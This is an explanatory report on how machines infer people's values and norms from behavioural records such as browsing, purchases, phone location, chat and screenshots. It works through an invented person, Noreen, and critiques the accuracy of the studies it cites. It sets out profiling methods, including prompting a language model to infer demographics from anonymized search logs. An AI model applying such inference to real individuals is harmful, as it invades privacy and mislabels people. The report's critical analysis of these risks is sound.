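# Learning Moral Norms from Personal Data: How Machines Infer Values from Behavioural Records, and the Risks to Privacy, Autonomy and Legitimacy

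## What it means to learn values from behavioural records

Learning values from behavioural records means working out what people care about from data left by their ordinary activity, without asking them. A behavioural record is a trace of something a person did, such as a web page opened, a purchase, a phone's location, an app in use or a message typed to a chatbot. An inference is a conclusion about the person that goes beyond the record. Markus Christen, Mark Alfano and colleagues named the practice "morality mining" in a chapter of *Ethical Data Mining Applications for Socio-Economic Development* (Rahman and Ramos, 2013). The traces they considered ranged from opinions in blog comments to abstaining from meat, and they knew of no working application. Researchers have since built several. *Behavior2Value* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) infers shoppers' values from the logs of Taobao,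 one of the world's largest e-commerce platforms. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), a language model (software trained on large amounts of text) inferred people's values from about a month of casual chat.

Part of the appeal is cost. A questionnaire takes up each person's time, whereas a shopping platform's logs pile up anyway, and Hou and colleagues consider the standard value questionnaires too expensive for work on that scale. People also find their values hard to put into words. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, built value profiles from the chat histories of 18 people and showed each person the result; participants recognised patterns in how they came across to different people that they had sensed but never articulated. Wording makes its own trouble. In pilot work for *LKValues* (2026), a project on Sri Lankan values, many respondents marked "political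 freedom" as not very important, yet endorsed the idea more strongly when a question described a situation instead of using the term. (That is an argument for better questions at least as much as for records.)

People like to look good, so their answers may flatter them. Psychologists call this social desirability bias. This bias affects behaviour too. Christen and colleagues describe evidence that people share more and litter less in front of a poster of a face than in front of a poster of flowers.

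An invented person, Noreen, illustrates the difficulties. Her phone has a Bible app, and once a week the phone stays near a church for a while. Her grocery orders contain no meat, and her browser opens a betting site late at night.

### From behaviour to preference to value

Behaviour is what happened, such as Noreen's supermarket account ordering lentils and no meat. A preference is a ranking of one option over another. Economists often infer preferences directly from choices, hence the term revealed preference. Doing this with Noreen's groceries assumes that she chose them, for herself, from options she knew about and could afford. Her considered preference is what she would want with adequate information, real options and time to reflect, and it may be different.

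Even correctly identifying a person's preference does not establish their motive. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives an example in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). A person who cooperates with a stranger in a one-off experiment may be an altruist, may enjoy being kind, or may be following a rule, and the experimenter sees the same choice in each case.

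A value is broader than a preference. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 1992 definition of values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance", which guide the life of a person or a group. To infer a concern for animals from Noreen's lentils, we have to assume a belief that connects the two. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* (Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues, 2019) calls this a value-instantiating belief. In its example, someone who cares about nature will want an electric car only if she believes that electric cars are better for the environment. If she thinks they are worse, the same value will put her off buying one.

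Ponizovskiy and colleagues tested the idea in an online experiment with 1,724 people. Participants read short descriptions that presented a choice neutrally, as serving a value, or as working against it. Participants' beliefs about the choice then strongly affected how well their values predicted their attitude and their intention to act, and determined whether the link was positive or negative. A system that maps meat-free shopping onto concern for animals is therefore attributing a belief to Noreen, presumably the one most common in its training data. Such beliefs vary from place to place. The researchers cite work on religious people in different countries, which found that religiosity went with valuing tradition and conformity where church and state were on good terms. Where church and state were in conflict, that link was weaker, and religiosity went more with concern for people in general.

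Describing values as "trans-situational" also assumes that what shows up in one setting holds in others. Koo and colleagues found reason to doubt this. They built a separate profile for each of a participant's relationships, and could use the profiles to identify which relationship a held-out conversation came from, at twice the odds of guessing. A profile built from Noreen's work messages may therefore be quite accurate about her at work but less accurate about her elsewhere.

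### What makes a rule a norm

Unlike a value, which belongs to an individual, a norm exists between people. On Bicchieri's account, a norm often produces a regularity in behaviour but is not itself that regularity. She brushes her teeth whether or not anyone else does, but she would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. Only the second case involves a norm, because her preference depends on what she expects of others.

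Her definition in *The Rules We Live By* concerns situations in which people could all gain by cooperating but each has some reason not to. A rule *R* is a social norm for such situations, within a population, if enough of its members meet two conditions:

1. They know that *R* exists and that it applies.
2. They prefer to follow *R*, provided that they hold a pair of expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough other people follow *R*. The normative expectation is that enough other people expect them to follow it, and perhaps stand ready to punish them if they don't.

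Under this definition, a norm can exist even if nobody follows it. Bicchieri cites Turnbull's study of the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and create a debt. Logs of their movements would show almost no reciprocity, even though a norm of reciprocity explains what they did. A system could just as easily make the opposite mistake and infer a value that most people don't hold. Bicchieri describes women who dislike wearing a veil but wear it anyway, each supposing that the others do so from conviction. Everyone complies with a rule that few of them endorse, which social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. A system that interpreted the practice as a shared value would be wrong about most of the people in its data.

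Both cases lack information about what people expect, which logs seldom contain. An experimenter in a laboratory can change people's expectations and watch whether their choices change. Outside the laboratory, researchers mostly have to rely on questionnaires, according to a review of Bicchieri's later book, *Norms in the Wild*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), a project on cultural differences, asks participants which values they personally endorse and, separately, what they believe their community expects, even if they disagree with it.

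So inferring a norm from a value requires assuming that people share the value and believe that others act on it and hold them to it.

Bicchieri would not call the result a *moral* norm. She reserves that term for rules that demand unconditional commitment, at least in principle. Most people, for example, would feel revulsion at killing even if everyone around them killed. Records pooled from many people can reveal, at best, one of her conditional rules. In this report, "moral norm" therefore means a rule that people in a group follow partly because they believe others follow it and think it ought to be followed. A rule that Noreen would keep whatever her neighbours did is one of her values.

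### Two scales for measuring values

Most attempts to infer values from records use one of two scales from psychology. *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours* (Kalimeri, Beiró et al., 2017) uses both.

Moral foundations theory, first set out in 2004, sorts moral concerns into five kinds: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Care and fairness protect individuals, while the other three hold groups together. The original questionnaire has 30 items in two parts. In one part, people rate how relevant various considerations are to their judgements of right and wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. In the other, they agree or disagree with moral statements, such as that people should avoid disgusting acts even when these harm nobody. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) introduced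 a new questionnaire, developed with data from 25 populations, because scores on the old one did not compare well between countries. The old one also combined equality (everyone gets the same) and proportionality (rewards match contributions) under fairness, although people can care about one without the other. The new version measures them separately and so has six foundations.

Schwartz's scale covers values in general, moral or not. The original theory has ten.

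| Broad aim | Value | What a person who holds it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | To think and act independently |
| | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge |
| Openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards |
| | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability, for self and society |
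| | Conformity | To avoid upsetting others or breaking social rules |
| | Tradition | To keep the customs of a culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of the people close to her |
| | Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature |

Schwartz's ten basic values form a circle, in which neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict. The divisions are somewhat arbitrary, like those between colours, and Schwartz and colleagues later divided the same circle into 19 values. Researchers measure the values by showing respondents short portraits of imaginary people and asking how similar each person is to them. One person can hold conflicting values, and Schwartz (2022) lists tradition against hedonism among the conflicts that people experience nearly everywhere. If one phone's records show both a Bible app and a betting site, the data isn't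 necessarily wrong.

### From records to a general norm

The process has four steps, and the first is collection. Kalimeri and colleagues recruited 7,633 Americans who agreed to a month of logging, 5,008 on desktop computers and 2,625 on phones. Hou and colleagues used 5,440 cases, each consisting of a single completed order plus everything the shopper did in the same product category over the preceding day, which came to 341 actions on average.

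Next, a model infers a value profile, a stored description of one person's values as scores or sentences. One method is to train the model on data from people who have supplied both behavioural records and questionnaire answers. Kalimeri's participants also filled in the two questionnaires, and the researchers trained models to predict the answers from the logs, with less success than for demographic facts. Because such a model is trained to predict questionnaire answers, it has the same weaknesses of questionnaires that made behavioural records attractive.

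Another method compares the record with written descriptions of how a person with a given value behaves. In Hou and colleagues' system, which uses its own list of consumer values, a language model condenses the log into a summary and gives each description *i* of a value *v* a score $s_i$ from 0 to 3 for how well the summary fits it. Each description also has a weight $w_i$ for how telling it is. The raw score for the value is the weighted average,

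$$\text{Raw}(v)=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

and the system then subtracts the mean raw score across all the candidate values. The subtraction matters. What remains is how far one value stands out from the rest in that purchase, so a shopper for whom everything mattered a great deal and one for whom nothing did would both come out flat. Human reviewers corrected the labels, and a case with too little evidence gets the label "none".

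Koo and colleagues let their model answer "no data" for any value that didn't come up in a conversation. In pilot tests without this option, the model gave such values low ratings, as if the person had rejected them. Noreen's records contain nothing about how she treats her friends, so a poorly designed system could give her a low score for benevolence.

In the third step, someone uses the profile on the person it describes. Koo and colleagues say that inferences from digital traces are usually used for engagement, advertising and customer retention. As an alternative, they offer a tool that gives people their own profiles for self-reflection. Christen and colleagues foresaw employers testing the moral competence of job applicants.

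Finally, a designer may pool many profiles and treat the result as a norm for people in general. A pooled profile may not match any actual person. Christen and colleagues imagine a "Kantian" type who values autonomy in a particular way and is prone to guilt and shame. A system might attribute the guilt to someone who shares only the view about autonomy. Pooling also loses the expectations on which Bicchieri's account depends. If thousands of Noreen's neighbours also visit betting sites at midnight, the data show that betting is common there, but not that the neighbours approve of it, let alone that it is right.

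### What a system might conclude about Noreen

| Record | Possible conclusion | What else could leave the same record |
|---|---|---|
| Bible app | She is a Christian and values tradition | A literature course; a faith she has since left |
| Weekly stop near a church | She attends services | Choir practice, a food bank shift, a support group in the hall, a bus stop outside |
| Meat-free groceries | She cares about animals or the environment (universalism), or about purity | Medical advice; a tight budget; a butcher who takes cash |
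| Betting site late at night | She values pleasure or excitement, and has little self-control | A compulsion she is trying to break; someone else using the phone |

Some of these guesses are weaker than others, and more data can either strengthen or overturn them. The first two records support each other, and if the weekly stop falls on a Sunday morning, churchgoing becomes rather likely. But if it falls on a Tuesday evening, when a group for people with gambling problems meets in the church hall, the stop and the betting site suggest a woman trying to stop gambling, and the religious reading loses half its evidence.

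If Noreen does believe that gambling is wrong, the gap between her belief and her conduct still needs interpreting. Christen and colleagues distinguish between the hypocrite, the person who is struggling to change but lacks the willpower, and the person who hasn't noticed that she is acting against her own convictions. A log of page visits would look much the same for all three.

To have privacy, Noreen must keep some control over who learns such things about her, and information must pass from one setting to another only as the norms of the first setting allow. Philosophers call this second condition contextual integrity. To have autonomy, she must remain able to form, examine and revise her own values, and to act on them. The pooled values are a legitimate guide to what a system does only if the people affected have good reason to accept them.

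## Predicting values from browsing, purchase and location data

Researchers can also check how often guesses like those about Noreen are right by training a model on people who have supplied both records and questionnaire answers. Computer scientists call this supervised prediction because the model learns from examples that come with the answers.

### From a list of websites to a guess

Kalimeri and colleagues followed the usual procedure:

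1. They built a table with a row for each participant and a column for every website or app that anyone had used. Each cell holds how often that person used it. Most cells are empty, since most people never visit most sites.
2. They gave each row a label. For each value, people who scored above the median on the questionnaire counted as "High" and the rest as "Low".
3. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to predict the label from the rest of the row.
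4. They tested it on people it had not seen. They split the participants into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, then rotated until every group had served as the test.

With thousands of columns, some combination of websites will separate the Highs from the Lows by luck. Only the last step, testing the pattern on new people, can show whether this has happened.

The classifier was a random forest, which consists of many decision trees. A tree is a series of questions about a person's row of data, such as whether they opened a Bible app more than twice, and each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire (2019), in *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?*, compare this method to diagnosing depression. One therapist may well be wrong, but the most common diagnosis among several hundred therapists is more likely to be right.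 Each tree learns from a random sample of people and considers only some of the columns at a time, so different trees make different mistakes. The trees' combined output for each person is a number between 0 (Low) and 1 (High).

### What a score of 67% means

Kalimeri and colleagues report their results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen High person a higher number than a randomly chosen Low person. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect classifier scores 100%. The best result for any moral foundation was 67%, for purity.

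The share of people who end up with the right label is lower than that. The paper doesn't give it, but we can estimate it with two assumptions. One is that the High and Low groups are the same size, which splitting at the median more or less guarantees. The other is that the classifier's numbers form a bell curve within each group, with the same spread. If the centres of the two curves are *d* standard deviations apart, then

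$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),\qquad \text{share correct}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. An AUROC of 0.67 makes *d* about 0.62, and a dividing line halfway between the centres then puts 62% of people on the correct side. Out of 1,000 people, about 380 get the wrong label. Tossing a coin would mislabel 500.

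| What the classifier predicted | Best AUROC | Wrong labels per 1,000 people (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | 67% | 380 |
| Authority | 66% | 390 |
| Loyalty | 63% | 410 |
| Care | 62% | 410 |
| Fairness | 58% | 440 |
| Universalism (best of Schwartz's ten values) | 62% | 410 |
| Benevolence (worst of the ten) | 56% | 460 |
| Gender | 90% | 180 |

The other Schwartz values fell between universalism and benevolence. (The paper's text swaps the names of self-enhancement and self-transcendence, two of Schwartz's broad aims, but both scored 59%, so the slip makes no difference here.)

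These figures slightly overstate how well the method works. The researchers tried four versions of the data (desktop browsing, phone browsing, phone apps, and phone browsing and apps together), and the table shows only whichever did best. Purity scored 67% from phone apps but 64% from desktop browsing, and benevolence scored 50% from phone apps, which is no better than guessing.

Some demographic facts were not much easier to predict than values. When Kalimeri and colleagues reduced marital status to two categories, the AUROC was 65%, slightly below that for purity. The AUROC for distinguishing Democrats from Republicans was 70%. Gender was unusually easy to predict, so using it as the benchmark makes the predictions of values look worse than they should.

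### What the classifier noticed

Using a Bible app, as Noreen does, was the strongest sign of high purity in the phone data, and it also suggested high conformity and low achievement. Visits to the petition site change.org and to an animal-rescue site suggested high care. Readers of the Huffington Post and NPR tended to score low on authority. Other signs are harder to explain. The strongest sign of high care was using a mobile hotspot, while using the Papa John's pizza app suggested low care.

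The ten strongest predictors of valuing tradition were all negative. The classifier was more likely to rate people as traditional if they did not use services such as Amazon, Yelp, YouTube, Snapchat and Wikipedia. Not using these services is also typical of older people and of people who don't do much on their phones. Snapchat use was one of the best predictors of being under 25, and it counted towards openness to change and against tradition. The classifier may therefore be partly estimating people's age and inferring their values from that, in which case it could be right on average and still misjudge young people who value tradition.

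Gladstone and colleagues compared bank records with age and gender as predictors of seven psychological traits. They measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average correlation was 0.11 using age and gender alone, 0.19 using spending alone, and 0.20 using both. Spending therefore carried information that age and gender did not, although age and gender predicted one trait, agreeableness, better than a year of bank records did.

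### Why the scores were low

The logging software stored only domain names, so the records might show that two people had spent the same time on Wikipedia, but not that one was reading about saints and the other about poker. The participants had also agreed to the logging and were paid. Someone in Noreen's position might well have stayed off the betting site for the month, or declined to take part.

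Another reason, Kalimeri and colleagues suggest, is that people reveal their values on particular occasions, and a month of ordinary browsing may contain few such occasions. They expected longer observation to help, but their own tests only partly support this. For the 1,210 most active desktop users, they varied the number of each person's websites given to the classifier from one to 200. Beyond roughly 40 sites, adding more made little difference. Gladstone and colleagues found that gains from spending data also levelled off. The average correlation rose from 0.15 with one month of data to 0.19 with six months, and a full year brought no further increase.

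The questionnaires are also imperfect, but their unreliability can't be the main explanation. If a person's answers to the questions about tradition are inconsistent, no classifier can reliably predict the total. A standard measure of this consistency, on which 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for purity and only 0.60 for tradition. But it was highest for achievement, at 0.86, and the classifier still scored 59% on achievement.

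The comparison Kalimeri and colleagues offer doesn't support the view they lean towards, that browsing is the wrong kind of evidence and people reveal their values in what they say. In *Understanding individuals' personal values from social media word use*, Chen and colleagues (2014) also sorted people into high and low scorers, using the words in their posts, and got AUROCs of 56% to 61%.

Facebook Likes, the pages and posts that users had publicly marked as liked, had looked more promising. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel made predictions from them in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013). Kalimeri and colleagues report that the AUROC was 93% for gender, 85% for political party and 73% for smoking, compared with 64% for smoking from browsing and apps. The study became one of the most influential in the field, but its predictions covered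 demographic facts, habits and personality traits rather than values. When later researchers used Likes to predict Schwartz's values, they got low scores, which they reported only in a supplement.

Gladstone and colleagues suggest why Likes might reveal more than logs do. Psychologists distinguish identity claims, which people make deliberately to show others who they are, from behavioural residue, the traces they leave unintentionally. A Like is an identity claim, while a supermarket bill is mostly residue. Residue may be less distorted by self-presentation, but it includes many things that have little to do with the person's character, such as rent and presents for other people. Another possible reason Likes predict questionnaire answers well is that both are ways of describing oneself.

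### Purchases

Bertrand and Kamenica (2020), in *Coming apart?*, asked whether groups of Americans were growing culturally more distant. They measured the distance between two groups by how often an algorithm could tell which group a person belonged to. Their consumption data came from a large annual survey covering over 7,000 products and brands, with questions such as whether the household had used Grey Poupon mustard in the last six months. Because respondents reported their purchases themselves, the data fall somewhere between a questionnaire and a behavioural record.

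From 1994 to 2009, what people consumed predicted whether they were liberal or conservative with a little over 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This is the share of people correctly labelled, so it should be compared with the 62% for purity, not the 67%. The task was easier in one respect, because the researchers left out everyone who described themselves as middle of the road. Conservatives were more likely to go fishing and buy Jell-O, while liberals drank more alcohol and were more likely to go to Starbucks.

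No single item has to be very informative for the prediction to work. In 2009 the television programme that best separated the two camps was *The O'Reilly Factor*, on Fox News. Knowing whether a person watched it was enough to identify their camp correctly 57% of the time, compared with 71% for knowing every programme they watched.

Bertrand and Kamenica predicted which group people belonged to, not what they valued. Two conservatives may buy the same brands but disagree about how important obedience is. Purchases also depend on how much money people have. Bertrand and Kamenica could tell from purchases whether a household was rich or poor at least 85% of the time, and owning a dishwasher was among the best clues. They remark that poor households presumably lack dishwashers because they can't afford them or have no room, not because they prefer washing up by hand.

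Gladstone and colleagues came closer to measuring a value. Through a British money-management app, they obtained a year of bank and card records from 2,193 people, about two million transactions, along with answers to a short survey. They measured each category of spending as a share of the person's total, so £50 on books out of £3,000 counted the same as £500 out of £30,000. One of the traits they predicted was materialism, which they measured with statements such as "I like a lot of luxury in my life". The scale they drew on treats materialism as a value that consumers hold.

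The correlation between predicted and actual materialism was 0.33, the highest of the seven traits. The average for the Big Five personality traits was 0.15. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.33 puts about 61% of people on the correct side of the median, almost the same as the result for purity. People who spent more on jewellery tended to be more materialistic, and those who gave more to charity tended to be less so. Predictions were slightly worse for people in deprived areas, perhaps because local shops give them fewer chances to buy what suits their character.

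Tovanich, Centellegher and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring psychological traits from spending categories and dynamic consumption patterns*, repeated the analysis with 1,306 bank customers and added information about how their spending changed over time. Materialism and self-control were again easier to infer than broad personality traits. Bank records seem to reveal attitudes to money and possessions better than character in general.

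### Location

In *Religious Worship Attendance in America* (2024), the economist Devin Pope used records like Noreen's weekly stop near a church, drawn from about 2.1 million American phones between April 2019 and February 2020. The data came from a company that collects locations from phones whose owners let apps, such as weather apps, track them. Pope kept only phones that recorded at least one visit somewhere on 325 of the 335 days.

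To exclude visits for other purposes, such as preschool or choir concerts, he counted a visit to a place of worship only if it fell on that religion's usual day, such as Sunday for a Baptist church or Saturday for a Seventh-day Adventist one. He then assigned each phone to the religion whose buildings it visited most. By this measure, 5% of people attended weekly, which he defined generously as 36 weeks out of 47. In surveys, about 22% say they do.

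Pope's rule counts only visits on the day of worship, so it excludes Noreen's stop if it falls on a Tuesday. When he counted visits on any day of the week, the share of weekly attenders rose from 5% to 9%. More than four in ten of the phones that were at a place of worship nearly every week were therefore not there that often on the day of worship. Some of their owners were no doubt praying, but others were there for different reasons, such as collecting children.

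Pope measured attendance and inferred affiliation, but he did not measure values, and his data include no questionnaire answers about them. The phone data may also miss some worshippers, such as Orthodox Jews, who don't use phones on the Sabbath. Pope estimates that about 14% of Americans attend in a typical week, whereas a government survey that asks people how they spent the previous day found that 19% attend on a typical Sunday.

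Even so, the gap between 5% and 22% is too wide for missing phones to explain easily. Pope suggests faulty memory and social desirability bias as explanations. If some respondents report how often they feel they ought to attend church, their answers may be a decent guide to their values despite misstating their attendance. The phone data would then be more accurate about behaviour but less informative about values.

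### Weak for a person, strong for a town

A classifier that mislabels 380 people in 1,000 is a bad basis for judging Noreen, but it can still be useful to someone who doesn't care about her in particular. Suppose an advertiser wants to reach people high in purity and contacts only the tenth of the population with the highest scores. On the bell-curve assumptions above, about three-quarters of them will be High, compared with half of a random sample. The advertiser wastes fewer messages and loses little when one goes to the wrong person.

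Averages over many people can be more accurate still. Suppose that 60% of one town and 40% of another are High in purity. A classifier that is right 62% of the time, for Highs and Lows alike, will label about 52% of the first town High and 48% of the second. Both figures are wrong, but they are in the right order, and with 10,000 people in each town chance would almost never reverse them. Anyone who knows the error rate can also recover the true figures. If *p* is the real share of Highs and *q* the share that the classifier labels High, then

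$$q=0.62\,p+0.38\,(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-0.38}{0.24}.$$

This works because mistakes in one direction offset mistakes in the other by a predictable amount, and it fails when the error rate differs from place to place. Pope tested his phone data by predicting attendance at sports events. For baseball games, the average prediction was 30,364 and the true average was 30,313. For professional basketball, the prediction was 12,532 and the true figure was 17,874. The shortfall was worst in dense cities. One cause may be that the data recorded some spectators as visiting a bar inside the arena, an error that adding more phones would not correct.

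Predictions of values can go wrong in the same way. The correlation between religious practice and valuing tradition is stronger in some countries than in others, so a classifier trained where it is strong will overestimate how traditional churchgoers are in countries where it is weak. Covering more people doesn't correct this error. Even when the overall figure for a town is correct, it doesn't identify which residents are mislabelled.

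### Newer methods

The participants in Kalimeri and colleagues' study did their browsing around 2015, and the random forest was given no information about what each website contained. It could relate two news sites, such as npr.org and nytimes.com, only through the visitors they shared, so 67% may not be an upper limit.

Researchers have since changed the records and methods they use. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) also divides people into high and low scorers on each moral foundation, but predicts each person's group from the language of 107,798 Facebook posts by 2,691 people. *Less Is Moral* (2026) looks for moral foundations in what people endorse. *ValueGraph* (2026) uses signals of people's values to train general-purpose numerical summaries of users, which other systems can use.

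The method that differs most from the others doesn't use a table of labelled people. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) gives a language model a person's Google search history and tells it to act as an expert in predicting demographics. The model writes two or three sentences of reasoning and then names a category, such as the person's level of education or how they voted in India's 2024 general election. These are still facts about group membership. But the model relies on general knowledge from its training, so its users don't need to recruit thousands of volunteers and pay them to fill in questionnaires.

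## Language models that infer motives and values

The random forest that Kalimeri and colleagues trained could predict only the attributes it was trained on, and only as a number between Low and High. A language model can describe a person in sentences, without labelled examples of what it describes. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) used such models to build a system that draws inferences from screenshots of a person's computer. It inferred that one user was struggling to fix bugs in a research project and that another was unhappy at work, which no column of website visits records.

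A language model's written claims about a person's values are harder to check than numerical scores. Researchers can compare a predicted purity score with the person's questionnaire answers, but no questionnaire covers everything a model might write. To check a written claim, they mostly ask the person whether it is true, so the result depends heavily on how far we trust the reply.

### From screenshots to statements

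Shaikh and colleagues call their design a General User Model. It keeps a running list of statements about one person and updates it in a loop:

1. **Observe.** The software takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks. A model that can process images turns it into a transcript and a description of what the user did. Emails and notifications can go in too, and a filter tries to remove anything the user would not expect the system to keep.
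2. **Propose.** A language model writes out what the transcript suggests about the user, then a statement, then a confidence score from 1 to 10. It also scores how quickly the statement will go out of date.
3. **Retrieve.** The system searches its list for older statements on the same subject, first by shared words and then with a language model that marks each one as identical, similar or unrelated.
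4. **Revise.** The language model compares the old and new statements, along with the evidence for each, and rewrites them. Confidence can go up or down.

In the paper's example, the list already includes a statement that the user periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6. A new statement, also with a confidence of 6, is that the user sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The revised statement is that the user "is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10.

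That looks too high. Suppose a score of 6 means a 60% chance. Starting from even odds, two independent observations that each justify 60% confidence in the same conclusion would together justify about 69%. The revised statement also describes the habit as a distraction, which the two earlier statements did not. The system prompts the language model for a confidence score instead of calculating one from the evidence. Shaikh and colleagues found these scores more reliable than the probabilities the model assigns to its own words.

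The score for going out of date matters for values, which are supposed to last. When the system searches its list, it multiplies each statement's relevance by

$$\gamma=e^{-2\alpha t},$$

where *t* is the statement's age in days and $\alpha$ is its decay score. With $\alpha=0.1$, a statement keeps 82% of its weight after a day and 25% after a week. With $\alpha=1$, it keeps 14% after a day. (Elsewhere the paper gives a lasting fact, being a PhD student, a higher score than a passing one, which under this formula would make it fade faster. One of the two is presumably a slip.) If Noreen has a value that she seldom acts on, it will soon drop out of the system's searches unless the language model has marked it as lasting.

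### What 76% accuracy means here

Eighteen people, most of them from a university, gave the system their last 200 emails. Each then judged 30 statements as right or wrong, ten from the full system and ten from each of two simpler versions. On average, they judged 76% of the full system's statements right, including every statement with the top confidence score.

The simpler versions did about as well as the full system. One revised its statements without searching for relevant old ones and was right 73% of the time. The other neither revised nor searched and was right 74% of the time. But when participants compared statements side by side, they preferred the full system's in 62% of its comparisons.

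According to Shaikh and colleagues, the extra steps mainly improved calibration, meaning how well the confidence scores match the truth. They measured it with the Brier score,

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the confidence in statement *i* as a fraction, and $y_i$ is 1 if the statement was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, against 0.36 for the version that revised without searching.

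A system that attached 76% confidence to every statement, without distinguishing true ones from false ones, would score 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.18. The full system did only slightly better. Most of its error came from underconfidence, which the researchers consider safer than overconfidence. The statements it made with the highest confidence were all correct, which is more encouraging, but these were only some of 180 statements, and the researchers mention a handful of confident mistakes elsewhere. For one participant, the system mistook the contents of a phishing email for a personal interest, with fairly high confidence.

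How impressive 76% is also depends on how easily the statements could have been wrong. One participant marked as correct a statement that they were aware of the risks of investing, including the possible loss of money, which most adults could say. Psychologists call people's readiness to accept such general descriptions as personal the Barnum effect. In other statements, the system went further. It concluded from occasional food deliveries that someone valued convenience and was willing to pay for it. This is close to a claim about values, and it rests on a few purchases.

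A second trial used screenshots collected over five days from five people, all acquaintances of the researchers or acquaintances of acquaintances. The system only collected data on the first day. On the other four, an assistant called Gumbo used the statements to offer help. Participants judged 79% of the statements to be right, but the system's Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.17 it would have scored by giving every statement 79% confidence. Plain facts, such as where a person worked, caused little surprise. Participants were divided over statements that judged their abilities or priorities. One felt validated by a remark about stress, and another found the system judgemental.

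### Layers of motives

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, object that systems of this kind describe what people do but not why. Their alternative starts with plain observations, for example that a user asked a chatbot to make a paper more theoretical and then rejected the result as pretentious. A language model goes through a whole day of observations and writes "insights" about the person's motives, each linked to the observations that support it. It then repeats the process on the insights from several days to produce broader ones.

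An observation can support several insights or none. Someone who spends the day on administrative chores may be taking on too much, if she has also volunteered for extra duties, or avoiding urgent work, if she has left some unfinished. Because the model processes the whole day together, it can connect events that have no words in common, such as Noreen's Tuesday stop at the church and her visits to the betting site. A lattice that linked these might infer either that she is trying to give up gambling or that she merely feels guilty about it.

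To test the method, nine people recorded their screens for at least four days. They then rated a total of 174 lattice insights and General User Model statements about themselves, in equal numbers, on a scale from -3 to 3. One General User Model statement was that a participant used a particular timer website in his work routine. An insight about the same man was that his productivity tools showed that he intended to work but did not always direct what he did.

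| Rating (from -3 to 3) | General User Model | Behaviour latticing |
|---|---|---|
| Depth: "reveals something important about who I am" | -0.37 | 1.17 |
| Accuracy | 1.72 | 1.30 |

Zhao and colleagues say that the gain in depth did not sacrifice accuracy, because the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). With only nine participants, this is weak evidence that accuracy was preserved. Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the loss from just below zero to about 0.9 points, which is compatible with either no loss or a substantial one. The researchers had expected some loss, since interpreting behaviour is riskier than describing it.

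Whether it is worth accepting a few false insights to get a helpful one depends on who reads them. Someone reading about herself may gladly do so because she can discard the insights that seem false to her, but an employer reading the same list cannot tell which ones to discard.

Some of the mistakes seem to come from the method. One insight treated a participant's cooking with friends as a problem for his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was bad. The language model is instructed to look for observations that are in tension, contradict one another or recur, so it will probably find tension in most people's lives. Another participant said that several insights described who she was during spring break, the only period the system had recorded.

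Several participants said they had learned things about themselves from the insights, and one thought a therapist would have needed several sessions to uncover as much. They may be right, but if people don't know their own motives, their accuracy ratings can't establish that the system has found them.

A second experiment relied less on people's knowledge of their own motives. Twelve other people rated actions that an AI assistant proposed for tasks they were working on. Some proposals drew on the inferred motives, and others only on the details of the task. Those that drew on motives scored higher for addressing the person's underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84 on a seven-point scale), while both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. The inferred motives were therefore of some practical help, whether or not each one was true.

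### Predicting values from a month of chat

Yun and colleagues had a firmer standard of comparison, because their participants filled in a values questionnaire before seeing what the system had inferred. The 20 participants, all in their twenties, sent a companion chatbot an average of 159 messages each. The questionnaire has 57 items, three for each of Schwartz's 19 values, answered on a scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro used each person's conversations to predict their answers to the same items and explain its predictions.

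Its answers matched the participants' exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. For the values as a whole, the Spearman correlation (which compares rankings) between inferred and self-reported scores was about 0.58.

These figures make the system look somewhat more accurate than it is. If people's answers and the guesses were both spread evenly over the six points, random guessing would come within one point 44% of the time. Real answers cluster, which makes guessing easier still. Yun and colleagues also report weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when two sets of answers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, and it penalises large misses more than small ones.

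| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Self-direction in action | 42.9% | 73.0% | 0.32 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
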